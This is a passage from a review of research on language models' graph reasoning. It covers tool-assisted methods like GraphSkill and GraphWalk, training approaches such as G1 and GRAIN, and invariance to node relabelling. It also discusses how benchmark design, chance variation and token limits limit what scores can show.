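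*GraphSkill* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that programs written by language models ran but gave wrong answers far more often than they crashed. Such errors are harder to notice than crashes. In the paper's first test, every program that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote ran without crashing, so all its failures were logical errors. Llama 3.3 70B made logical errors in 19.4% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 32.3%, while crashes accounted for less than 7% for both.

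GraphSkill tries to catch these errors with tests that the model writes itself. The model first looks up relevant routines in the NetworkX documentation. It then invents a few tiny graphs, works out the answers in words and checks whether its program gives the same answers. If not, it revises the program and tests it again. The method relies on models being dependable on tiny graphs. In a trial with single tasks on graphs of fewer than 10 nodes, all three models labelled every graph correctly.

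The table compares accuracy, in per cent, on graphs of 5,000 and 10,000 nodes and on smaller problems that combine two or three algorithms.

| Problems and method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large graphs, text | 12.4 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Large graphs, plain code | 85.2 | 66.2 | 39.1 |
| Large graphs, GraphSkill | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Combined tasks, text | 43.3 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
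| Combined tasks, plain code | 64.4 | 56.7 | 6.7 |
| Combined tasks, GraphSkill | 95.6 | 96.7 | 73.3 |

Qwen2.5 7B relied on a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which searched the documentation in every GraphSkill run. If a model misunderstands the task, the tests may also miss the error, because its program and its test answers can contain the same mistake. Even on combined tasks with fewer than five nodes, Qwen2.5 7B labelled only 66.7% of the graphs correctly.

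Looking up documentation contributed more than the tests did. Average accuracy on the small and combined problems fell from 91.7% to 78.3% without documentation, and to 86.7% without any checking and revision. But in GraphGym, looking up documentation made code worse on average and helped mainly when the prompt named a classical problem. GraphSkill's tasks are all built from classical algorithms, so the documentation nearly always contains something useful. For a LeetCode exercise told as a story, the closest match in the documentation may be the wrong algorithm.

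Code without such support can even backfire, as it did for GPT-4o on GraphArena's large NP-complete problems.

### Exploring a graph with tools

*GraphWalk* (Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman, 2026) gives models simpler tools, such as one that lists a node's neighbours. These tools always return correct edges, but the model has to decide which node to visit next and keep track of what it has found.

The first test used ten mazes of 10 × 10 cells. GPT-4.1 solved one maze when the prompt contained the whole maze and all ten when it could explore with tools. GPT-4.1 nano solved none either way, while the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini solved all ten without tools. The tools also made the task easier, because each cell came with its straight-line distance to the goal and one tool assembled the final path from the cells the model had visited.

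The second test asked 12 kinds of question about random graphs with meaningless names. On graphs of up to 100 nodes, tools raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 17.5% to 29.2%. Its average F1 score fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.43, because more of its answers were completely correct but the rest were less accurate. With tools, it found the nodes with a given property in all ten attempts but never counted nodes or edges correctly. It had no counting tool, so it had to keep the tally itself.

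Tools helped more on larger graphs. At 500 nodes, GPT-4.1 scored 26.7% with tools and 10.8% without. The reasoning model o4-mini, working without tools, fell from 49.2% at 100 nodes to 4.2% at 500. Ghandi and colleagues did not test reasoning models with tools. Specialist software isn't always enough, since GPT-5.4 missed most of REL's isomers even with a chemistry toolkit.

### What training teaches

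*Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning about training. Using their benchmark, NLGift, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on one kind of graph problem and tested them on another.

In one experiment, Llama 2 learned to find shortest paths in networks of friends. It then solved 24.2% of new problems about friends but only 2.8% of those about numbered nodes. Before training, it had solved 1.6% of the numbered problems, and training on numbered problems raised this to 21.2%. Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the possible gain carries over:

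share recovered = (score after training on the other kind − score before training) / (score after training on the same kind − score before training).

Here, the share is (2.8 − 1.6)/(21.2 − 1.6), or about 6%. Zhang and colleagues counted 80% or more as strong transfer. The models reached this level in 35% of cases when only the wording, the numbers or the shape of the graphs changed, and in no cases when the task changed. On realistic problems such as planning a sequence of everyday actions, training on artificial graphs made the results worse in 69% of cases. The training sets had only 500 or 1,000 examples, so broader training could still transfer better.

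G1 had much broader training. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models in two stages. First, the models learned to imitate about 4,500 step-by-step solutions, written by the larger Qwen2.5-32B and kept because they reached the right answer. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the models tried problems themselves and a program scored their answers. The problems came from a training set of 100,000, covering all 50 tasks in Erdős.

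Most answers earn a reward of 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. If the answer is a set of nodes, the model gets partial credit for overlap with the correct set. The model answers each problem several times, and training compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing because there is no better answer to compare them with. The first stage makes this less likely, because after it the model can already solve some of the harder problems.

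The table gives accuracy, in per cent, at each stage for the 7B model.

| Erdős tasks | Before training | After imitation only | G1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 57.4 | 72.6 | 95.1 |
| Medium | 42.6 | 75.7 | 88.9 |
| Hard | 18.9 | 38.5 | 50.4 |
| Challenging | 3.3 | 11.0 | 23.6 |
| Average | 32.1 | 51.3 | 66.2 |

More than half of the average gain came from imitation. But a version of the model trained only on final answers, without reasoning, scored 51.8% on Erdős. A model can therefore do fairly well by learning patterns that link questions to answers, the kind of learning that worried Zhang and colleagues.

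Some of G1's skill carried over to other benchmarks. Its average on GraphArena, where nodes are named after people and places, rose from 28.8% to 41.1%. On MATH, a test of general mathematics, imitation alone lowered the score from 69.8% to 65.8%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 71.8%. But G1-7B remained sensitive to the format of the graph, and other specialised models transferred worse. In GraphGym, GCoder scored below the ordinary Llama model it was trained from.

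### Rewarding the right graph

*GRAIN* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) combined training with tools. Its 4B model, based on Qwen3, writes the graph as structured data, chooses an algorithm and sends both to a program, which solves the problem and returns the result.

They trained and tested it on GRIT, a collection of six kinds of problem in 31 real-world settings. Each graph appears in eight versions, which combine two wordings (a plain graph problem or a story) with four naming schemes: ordinary numbers, random numbers, invented names such as "Xundral View", and a mixture in which one node can have several names.

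GRAIN's reward has one part for the answer and one for the graph. The graph part compares the edges that the model wrote down with the true edges, after matching up the names:

graph score = number of edges in both lists / number of edges in either list.

If the model finds three of the ring's four edges and invents one, its score is 3/5. It earns this partial credit even if its final answer is wrong, but a reply in an invalid format gets only a penalty. The reward encourages invariance only indirectly. It never compares two versions of the same graph, but a model that extracts the right graph from every version will send the solver the same structure each time.

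| Model and method | Average accuracy on GRIT (%) |
|---|---|
| G1-3B, text | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-nano, text | 30.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, tools | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 4B trained on examples, text | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 4B trained on examples, tools | 89.1 |
| GRAIN 4B | 95.8 |

Most of the improvement came from learning to use the solver, which raised accuracy by 52 points. Reinforcement learning added almost 7 more, and with it GRAIN extracted 97.3% of the graphs exactly, compared with 90.2% after training on examples alone. Without the graph reward, only 63.1% of the graphs were exact, even though the model still got about 95% of the edges right. Training without the varied names lowered accuracy to 79.2%.

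Exact recovery fell as graphs grew, from 99.6% for those with 10–15 nodes to 93.7% for those with 31–40, so a solver doesn't remove the problem of reading a large graph. GRAIN was also less accurate in settings it had not seen in training. Its accuracy there was 88.0% according to the main results but 81.3% according to an appendix. The model trained on examples alone scored 73.3%.

GRIT also shows how node names affect models without this training. On plain shortest-path problems, GPT-5-nano solved 83.3% when the names were ordinary numbers and 66.7% when they were random ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 96.6% and 91.5%. In the story versions, both models did better with random numbers. Each score seems to come from about 60 problems, so chance could explain some of these differences.

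GRIT's breadth-first search task is a poor test of invariance. When the search could visit several neighbours next, the marking rule requires visiting them in order of name. Starting from node 0 of the ring, the correct order is 0, 1, 3, 2. Swapping the names of nodes 1 and 3 leaves the edge list unchanged, so the correct answer is still 0, 1, 3, 2. A permutation-equivariant answer would become 0, 3, 1, 2, which is wrong under GRIT's rule.

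### Guaranteed consistency

Two other approaches give a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on what a model has learned. The first is canonical labelling, in which a program renumbers the nodes before passing the graph to the model. It gives each structure one standard numbering, so isomorphic graphs always become identical text.

A simple rule is to try every numbering and keep the adjacency matrix that gives the smallest number when its rows are joined together. The ring has three possible matrices:

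- 0101 1010 0101 1010
- 0110 1001 1001 0110
- 0011 0011 1100 1100

The third is the smallest, so the program would rewrite every version of the ring that way. Trying all the numberings of a 20-node graph would take far too long, but specialised programs such as nauty use the graph's structure to skip most numberings.

If two relabelled copies of a graph produce the same prompt, a model that always picks the most likely token will give the same answer for both. When the question or answer names particular nodes, the program also has to track those nodes and translate their names back.

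Canonical labelling can't fix a wrong answer, and it needs a correct list of edges. A program with that list could often solve the problem itself. To test isomorphism, for example, it could check whether the two graphs have the same edge list after canonical labelling. There appear to be no published results for language models that use canonical labelling on graph problems.

The second approach changes the model. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) guarantees that the order of listed items, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, doesn't affect the answer. An ordinary model numbers the tokens in a prompt from first to last. Set-LLM starts every item in a list at the same number, so none comes first. It also stops the tokens in one item from drawing information directly from those in another. Without this restriction, the model couldn't tell a prompt that praises Paris and criticises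 London from one that does the reverse.

Egressy and Stühmer tested their design on multiple-choice questions, using five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models needed further training to use the design, after which they did at least as well as ordinary models when the options came in random order.

If each edge were an item in the list, Set-LLM would give the same answer for all 24 orders of the ring's edges. Its answer could still change if the prompt gave an edge as 1-0 instead of 0-1, or if the nodes had new names, because both changes alter the tokens within an item. Following a path might also become harder, since information about one edge could reach another only through the rest of the text.

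Graph neural networks are designed to be unaffected by node names. For GraphGym, Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues trained them separately on each of 70 tasks with single-value answers. The networks averaged 45.5%, more than the 39.3% for language models working in words but less than the 61.1% for language models writing code.

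## What can these benchmarks show, and what can they not?

Graph benchmarks can show how often a particular model solves particular problems in a particular format. They are much weaker evidence of why it fails, because most change several things at once and few repeat a prompt often enough to separate a real effect from chance.

### The designs side by side

| Study or benchmark | Source of graphs | Nodes | What earns full credit | Mode | Models tested |
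|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thushalika and colleagues | Random | 5–20 | The right label | Text | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Herbst and colleagues | Pieces of larger graphs, with numbered nodes | Up to 35 | The right final answer | Text | Qwen2.5, G1, gpt-oss |
| Heyman and Zylberberg | Random | 4–12 | A valid colouring, or a correct "impossible" | Text | Six reasoning models, from o1-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
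| GraphOmni | Random | 5–30 | The right answer, if a program finds it in the reply | Text | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Qwen2.5 and others |
| GraphArena | Real networks and molecules | 4–50 | A complete solution that is the best possible | Text, some code | Ten models from 2024, including GPT-4o |
| GrAlgoBench | Real networks | 8–160 | A final answer that matches exactly | Text, some code | Mostly open models, plus GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
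| GraphGym | Generated by programs | 10–10,000 | A completely correct answer | Text and code | o4-mini and five families of open models |

None of these includes a leading model from late 2026.

Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues rated 13 benchmarks, including their own GraphGym, on five measures: graph size, task complexity, style of description, how the graph is given to the model, and where the tasks come from. GraphGym got full marks on all five, as expected, because they built it to cover them. None of the five covers relabelling, repeated runs or how answers are marked, which are the choices that matter most when explaining a failure.

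### What random graphs control and real ones add

A random generator lets researchers decide what varies. They can fix the number of edges, as Heyman and Zylberberg did, and give the nodes random names so that a model can't infer the answer from them. They can also generate new graphs for every test, so a model can't have seen them in training.

Researchers have less control over graphs taken from real networks than over generated ones. From GrAlgoBench's smallest graphs to its largest, the share of possible edges that are present falls from 31% to 4%, while the average number of neighbours per node rises from about three to about six. Making a graph larger always changes at least one of these measures, but with a generator researchers can choose which one. Each GrAlgoBench task also uses graphs from its own source. The spanning-tree graphs come from Sydney's streets and the diameter graphs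 from facts in Wikipedia, so a difference in performance between two tasks may partly reflect the different networks.

Real graphs have features that simple random graphs often lack, such as hubs and tight clusters, and their nodes have names that look like ordinary text. GPT-4o did worse on real graphs than on random graphs of similar size. But the pieces tested don't represent the whole network, because Tang and colleagues kept the nodes that a random walk visited most, which favours dense neighbourhoods.

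Familiar names bring another problem, because a model may already know how some of the nodes are related. One sample problem in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* asks for the diameter of a graph of eight nodes, including France, Paris, the village of Vendrest and the software company Clickteam. Clickteam's only edge leads to Paris. The shortest path from Clickteam to Vendrest goes through Paris and France, and the diameter is 3. A model that knows Clickteam is in France might add an edge between them, which would reduce the diameter to 2. General knowledge could also help a model that lost track of the edge between Paris and France, which is in the prompt.

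In GrAlgoBench's small comparison of formats, Qwen3-32B counted the nodes within a given distance on street networks of 31–50 nodes. Its majority accuracy was 66.7% with street names and 83.3% with numbers. On spanning trees, it was 13.3% with names and 26.7% with numbers. The names seem to have lowered accuracy, but few models will have memorised which London streets cross, and numbers also make the prompt shorter. A better test would shuffle the familiar names among the nodes, so that the text contained the same words but "Paris" might have Vendrest's edges. If accuracy fell, the model had probably been relying on what it knew about the real places.

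### What a final number hides

The answer to eight of GrAlgoBench's nine tasks is just a number, so two mistakes can cancel out. For example, a model counting the nodes within two steps of a starting node still gets the right total if it misses one and wrongly includes another.

Guessing is easier too, and it probably affected GrAlgoBench's results. Finding a diameter usually means searching from every node, while counting the nodes within a given distance takes one search. Yet on graphs of 51–80 nodes, all ten models in one breakdown had a higher best-of-eight score on diameters. QwQ-32B scored 87% on diameters and 63% on counting. Diameters, like clique sizes, fall within a narrow range, so eight attempts can easily include the right number by luck. The researchers suggest that training data favours classic problems such as diameter, but that alone should also have made the models' most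 common answers more accurate on diameters, which was true of only one of the ten. QwQ-32B's majority accuracy was 37% on diameters and 43% on counting.

The ninth task asks for the airport that can reach the fewest others within a given distance. If several airports tie, the answer is the one that comes last alphabetically. In the sample problem, AKL, BNE, HIR and NAN can't reach any other airport within the limit, so NAN is the answer only because of its name. Anyone who relabelled this graph would have to work out the answer again, or they would mistake a correct change for a failure of equivariance.

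GraphArena avoids most lucky guesses by requiring models to name the nodes in their answers. A list of nodes doesn't show how a model found them, so Heyman and Zylberberg also read the model's reasoning. All of these methods depend on a correct answer key, and about a fifth of the programs first written to produce GraphGym's answer key contained errors.

### Unfinished work

A model that runs out of tokens gets the same mark as one that reasons badly. GrAlgoBench limits each answer to 32,768 tokens. In its largest graphs, finding the diameter by searching from every node would mean reading about 113,000 entries. Even at one token per entry, a model couldn't write out the full search, so it has to find a shortcut, do some of the work without writing it down, or guess. Low scores on these graphs therefore reflect the token limit as well as the model's ability. Running the same problems with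 a higher limit would show how much the limit lowers scores.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, handled this better. They gave 18 models simple questions and counted unfinished answers and refusals separately from wrong ones. Unfinished answers made up about 2% of all failures, but they mattered for some models. Claude Haiku 5.5 hit the limit in 2.0% of its runs, spread over 14.7% of the groups of related questions. Counting every refusal, unfinished answer and technical error as correct would have raised its consistency score from 41.6% to 45.6%.

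Time limits used in building a benchmark can also make it look easier. The GraphGym researchers stopped generating a graph if it took more than ten minutes, and they discarded some problems because programs ran out of time. As a result, fewer tasks have 10,000-node graphs than 10-node graphs. If the missing tasks were the harder ones, the published scores understate how much accuracy falls as graphs get larger.

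### When a changed answer is only chance

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about graphs and is right 80% of the time, independently on each run. The names of the nodes have no effect on it. If we give it ten relabelled copies of a graph, the chance that it gets all ten right is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

Ten runs of the *same* prompt would also give 11%, so this result alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to names. Any two runs would disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. To detect an effect of names, we'd have to show that relabelled copies disagree more often than repeated runs do. With 400 graphs in each comparison, chance can produce a difference of about six percentage points, so a rise from 32% to 36% would be weak evidence of an effect.

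A second model could also have an accuracy of 80% by solving all ten copies of 80% of the graphs and no copies of the rest. A third could be perfectly invariant but useless because it answers "yes" every time.

Herbst and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which should make a model give the same answer to a given prompt every time (though rounding differences on shared hardware can still change it). An answer that changes after relabelling therefore shows that the model isn't invariant for that graph. But adding a space or rewording the first sentence might have changed the answer just as easily, so a test of whether the model is especially sensitive to names should compare relabelling with harmless edits like these.

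This problem affects average accuracy less, because random errors tend to cancel over many graphs. G1-7B's large drop on bipartite matching, where the original numbering revealed which side each node was on, is much better evidence than a few changed answers would be.

Herbst and colleagues attribute G1's steadier answers to better reasoning, and wrong answers could help to distinguish this from true invariance. A truly invariant model would make the same mistake on every relabelled copy of a graph, while a model that is consistent only because it is usually right would give different wrong answers across the copies. A model that defaults to one answer would also look consistent, so the wrong answers would have to differ between graphs to suggest invariance.

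### Reliability beyond graphs

Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026, distinguishes between repeating a question and changing it, which few graph studies do. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four. The questions in a family differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. The researchers ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

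The five best models scored 96–98% on single tries but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and got all four tries right on 97.5% of questions. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 91%, so most of its failures were on questions it got wrong repeatedly.

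Failing one question in a family did little to predict whether a model would fail the others. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got all four tries right on 93.8% of questions. It passed 80.5% of families, close to the 0.938⁴ ≈ 77% expected if the questions in a family were independent. Kelly and colleagues take this as a sign that models usually have the ability but don't apply it reliably. Some versions of a question were also much harder than others. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version had 78 failed runs, while the other three had 11 combined.

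This is good evidence that a high score on single tries can hide inconsistency, even in the newest models, but it is weak evidence about graphs. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. Most of the questions include an image, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. On text-only families, the nine best models had pass rates of 83–97%. The changes within a family can also alter the answer or the difficulty, whereas relabelling a graph leaves the underlying problem the same.

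### A controlled test

A test that separates these explanations would start with random graphs, random names and a random edge order. The first three comparisons in the table use a question about one graph, such as its diameter, and the others use the question of whether two graphs are isomorphic.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The same prompt, run repeatedly | Variation by chance |
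| New names, with every edge in the same place in the list | The effect of names |
| The same names, with the edges shuffled | The effect of order |
| A graph and an exact copy | A bias towards "non-isomorphic" |
| A relabelled copy, and a relabelled non-isomorphic graph with the same degrees | Whether "yes" and "no" depend on structure |
| A relabelled copy, with the node mapping required | Whether the model can find the match |

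The random starting order matters because, if the original list were sorted, renaming the nodes in place would leave it unsorted, and the test would mix the effect of names with the effect of order. For example, the edges of the ring of four nodes could be listed as 2-3, 0-1, 0-3, 1-2. The relabelling used earlier turns this into 3-1, 2-0, 2-1, 0-3. Neither list is sorted, and each edge keeps its place.

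Thushalika and colleagues did not include exact copies of graphs as a control. A model can pass this control by detecting that two strings are identical, so adding pairs with the same node names but the edges listed in a different order would help. For these pairs, the model has to compare edges but doesn't have to search for a matching between nodes. If a model identified exact and reordered copies correctly and failed only on relabelled ones, a general preference for "no" couldn't explain its errors.

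Even then, the new names might not have confused the model. Relabelling one graph of a pair makes the task harder because the model then has to work out which nodes correspond, whereas finding the diameter of a single graph takes the same work after relabelling. The diameter question is therefore the better test of sensitivity to names, and the pairs test whether the model can match nodes between graphs.

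A program can build the non-isomorphic partner by swapping the ends of two edges, which leaves every node's degree unchanged. In a ring of six nodes numbered 0 to 5 in order, replacing edges 2-3 and 0-5 with 0-2 and 3-5 produces two separate triangles. The program would check that the new graph is not isomorphic to the original, then relabel it the same way as the true copies. Both kinds of pair would have the same sizes and come from the same source, so a model couldn't do well by counting nodes or edges, or by always giving one answer.

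With 200 graphs and ten runs of each version, the first three comparisons would need only about 6,000 runs per model, far fewer than Herbst and colleagues used.

### From wrong answers to "understanding"

Thushalika and colleagues call permutation invariance "a fundamental requirement for valid structural reasoning". An answer based only on a graph's structure can't depend on the nodes' names. If a model's answer changes after relabelling, and chance can't explain the change, something besides structure affected it.

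That conclusion follows, but structure may still have played a part. A model might follow most of the edges correctly and still lose track of the last node in the list. In their revised paper, Thushalika and colleagues argue only that success on graph problems shouldn't count as strong evidence of understanding, and write that their results don't point to a limit in the architecture.

Others would say that many of these errors come from limited computation. GPT-5 mini, which solved none of GrAlgoBench's largest spanning-tree problems in words, solved all of them when it wrote code. It evidently knew a method and couldn't carry it out by hand. The researchers kept code out of their main results because the program takes over the remembering and the step-by-step work, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure unaided reasoning. But it means that a low score in words can't tell us whether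 a model knows what to do. (The code isn't proof of understanding either, since spanning-tree programs are in countless textbooks.)

Humanity's First Exam supports the same view. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort went from low to high, the share of maths and algorithm families it passed rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. A model that didn't understand the questions probably wouldn't gain so much from more reasoning. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by small models, the model worked out the right result but gave a different final answer. People working with pen and paper got 80.3% of their answers to the 315 candidate questions right, and a reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to human error rather than unclear questions. Few of us would conclude from these errors that the people didn't understand the questions.

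Response bias is a third possibility, and it may have little to do with graphs. A model that answers "non-isomorphic" whenever it is uncertain could show the same bias on any question about whether two things match.

These explanations predict different results. If the cause is limited computation, errors should become rarer with smaller graphs and more reasoning, and they shouldn't be tied to particular names. If a model relies on names or positions, its errors should change when those change, as the invented edges in graph colouring seemed to when the last two nodes changed from 6 and 7 to 10 and 11. If the cause is response bias, the model should do much better when it has to give a mapping instead of a yes or no.

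Passing an invariance test would prove less than failing one, because canonical labelling would make even a model that guesses from the first line of the prompt perfectly invariant. Good scores on other tests are not conclusive either. The GrAlgoBench researchers found that models' scores on their benchmark correlate at 0.77 with scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at 0.60 with scores on LongBench-v2, a test that uses long documents. They conclude that the benchmarks draw on similar skills. But stronger models tend to do better on almost everything, so two tests can correlate this well even if they measure quite different abilities.
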